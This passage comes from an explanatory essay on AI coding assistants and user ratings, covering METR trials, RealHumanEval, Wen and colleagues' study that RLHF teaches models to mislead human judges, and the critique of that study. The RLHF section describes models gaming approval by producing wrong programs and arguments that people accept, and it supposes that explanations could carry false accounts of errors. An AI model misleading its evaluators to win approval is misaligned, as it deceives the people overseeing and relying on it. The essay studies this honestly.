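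The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). The true saving is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

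People's own estimates have grown much faster. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One possible reason is that AI speeds up tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Nobody timed the respondents, so it is unclear whether people still overestimate the savings as much as they did in early 2025.

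### Choosing a model by its ratings

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers prefer the AI models that help them most. The 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI and took an average of 400 seconds per task. The others had either an AI chat window or autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Afterwards, they rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

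| Model | Time per task against no AI | Helpfulness | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 s less (p = 0.04) | 5.1 | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 s less (p = 0.12) | 3.3 | 5% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 s more | 4.2 | 9% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 s less (p = 0.10) | 6.9 | – |

Participants rated the smaller of the two CodeLlama models higher, but it saved no time. Participants who used the larger one in the chat window were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

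Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but that is a strong claim to base on so few models. Of the three models that came in both forms, GPT-3.5 had the highest rating and saved the most time, so the ratings ranked two of the three pairs correctly. The researchers also added GPT-4o later instead of assigning it at random with the others. The study better supports the weaker claim that programmers can give a higher rating to a less helpful model.

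### Training a model on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training can make such answers more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried this with a small model that writes programs. They had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They based this on a pilot in which people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own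 tests.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. When the researchers instead trained the model on the full set of tests, correctness improved and people accepted wrong programs far less often.

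The later programs were harder to read, so fluency cannot explain this result. Their more tangled structure led the students to rely more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. Approval can therefore rise when a text is too hard to check, as well as when it is easy to follow.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in a reading task, where a model answered questions about a story and argued for its answers. With one version of the reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they show that the software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that gave the rewards never saw the stories, so it could reward only how convincing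 an argument sounded. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for how people judge answers.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. Nor did they rerun the programming experiment, although they found that its software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The size of the original effect is therefore doubtful, especially for the reading task. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

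Neither Mozannar and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested explanations of errors. A learner can test the repair in an explanation by running the program, so a repair that didn't work would often get a bad rating. If the repair worked, the learner could miss a false account of the cause. Training on learners' approval might therefore produce explanations with a complete corrected program and a pleasant but unreliable account of what had gone wrong.

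Training on successful repairs would not solve this, because giving the learner a complete corrected program is also the surest way to get an immediate repair. A better target would be the learner's ability to fix the same kind of error later without help, but a developer would have to wait days or weeks for each result.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are the most direct evidence about frustration, and less frustration is a benefit in itself. One developer hesitated to join METR's second experiment because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after being used to taking an Uber. METR thinks developers avoided working without AI mainly because they expected to be slower, but these comments suggest that comfort matters to them too.

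A pleasant message may also keep some beginners from giving up, but satisfaction is a poor measure of persistence. In Nie and colleagues' course, offering students a chatbot made them less likely to take the exam. Teachers can measure persistence more directly by counting how many students attempt the next exercise.

Low ratings are useful for finding faults. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study had good reasons to give the larger CodeLlama model low ratings. Its chat responses took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the smaller CodeLlama model or GPT-3.5, and its autocomplete suggestions were often irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. In Choi and colleagues' first trial, students reported irrelevant or repeated hints. The researchers also noticed that some hints missed the problem students had described, so they included the students' descriptions in the prompt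 for the second trial.

A student who wanted the answer can also give a good hint a low rating. Such ratings may improve once students understand why they are getting hints. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active classes can feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, 75% of the students reported that the talk had made them more favourable to active learning, though the researchers had no comparison group. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course that he and his colleagues had converted to active learning.

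A toolmaker can tell the two kinds of complaint apart by adding a comment box to the thumbs-down button. A comment such as "Hint was not relevant" points to a fault in the tool, while a request for the full solution may mean the hint is working as intended.
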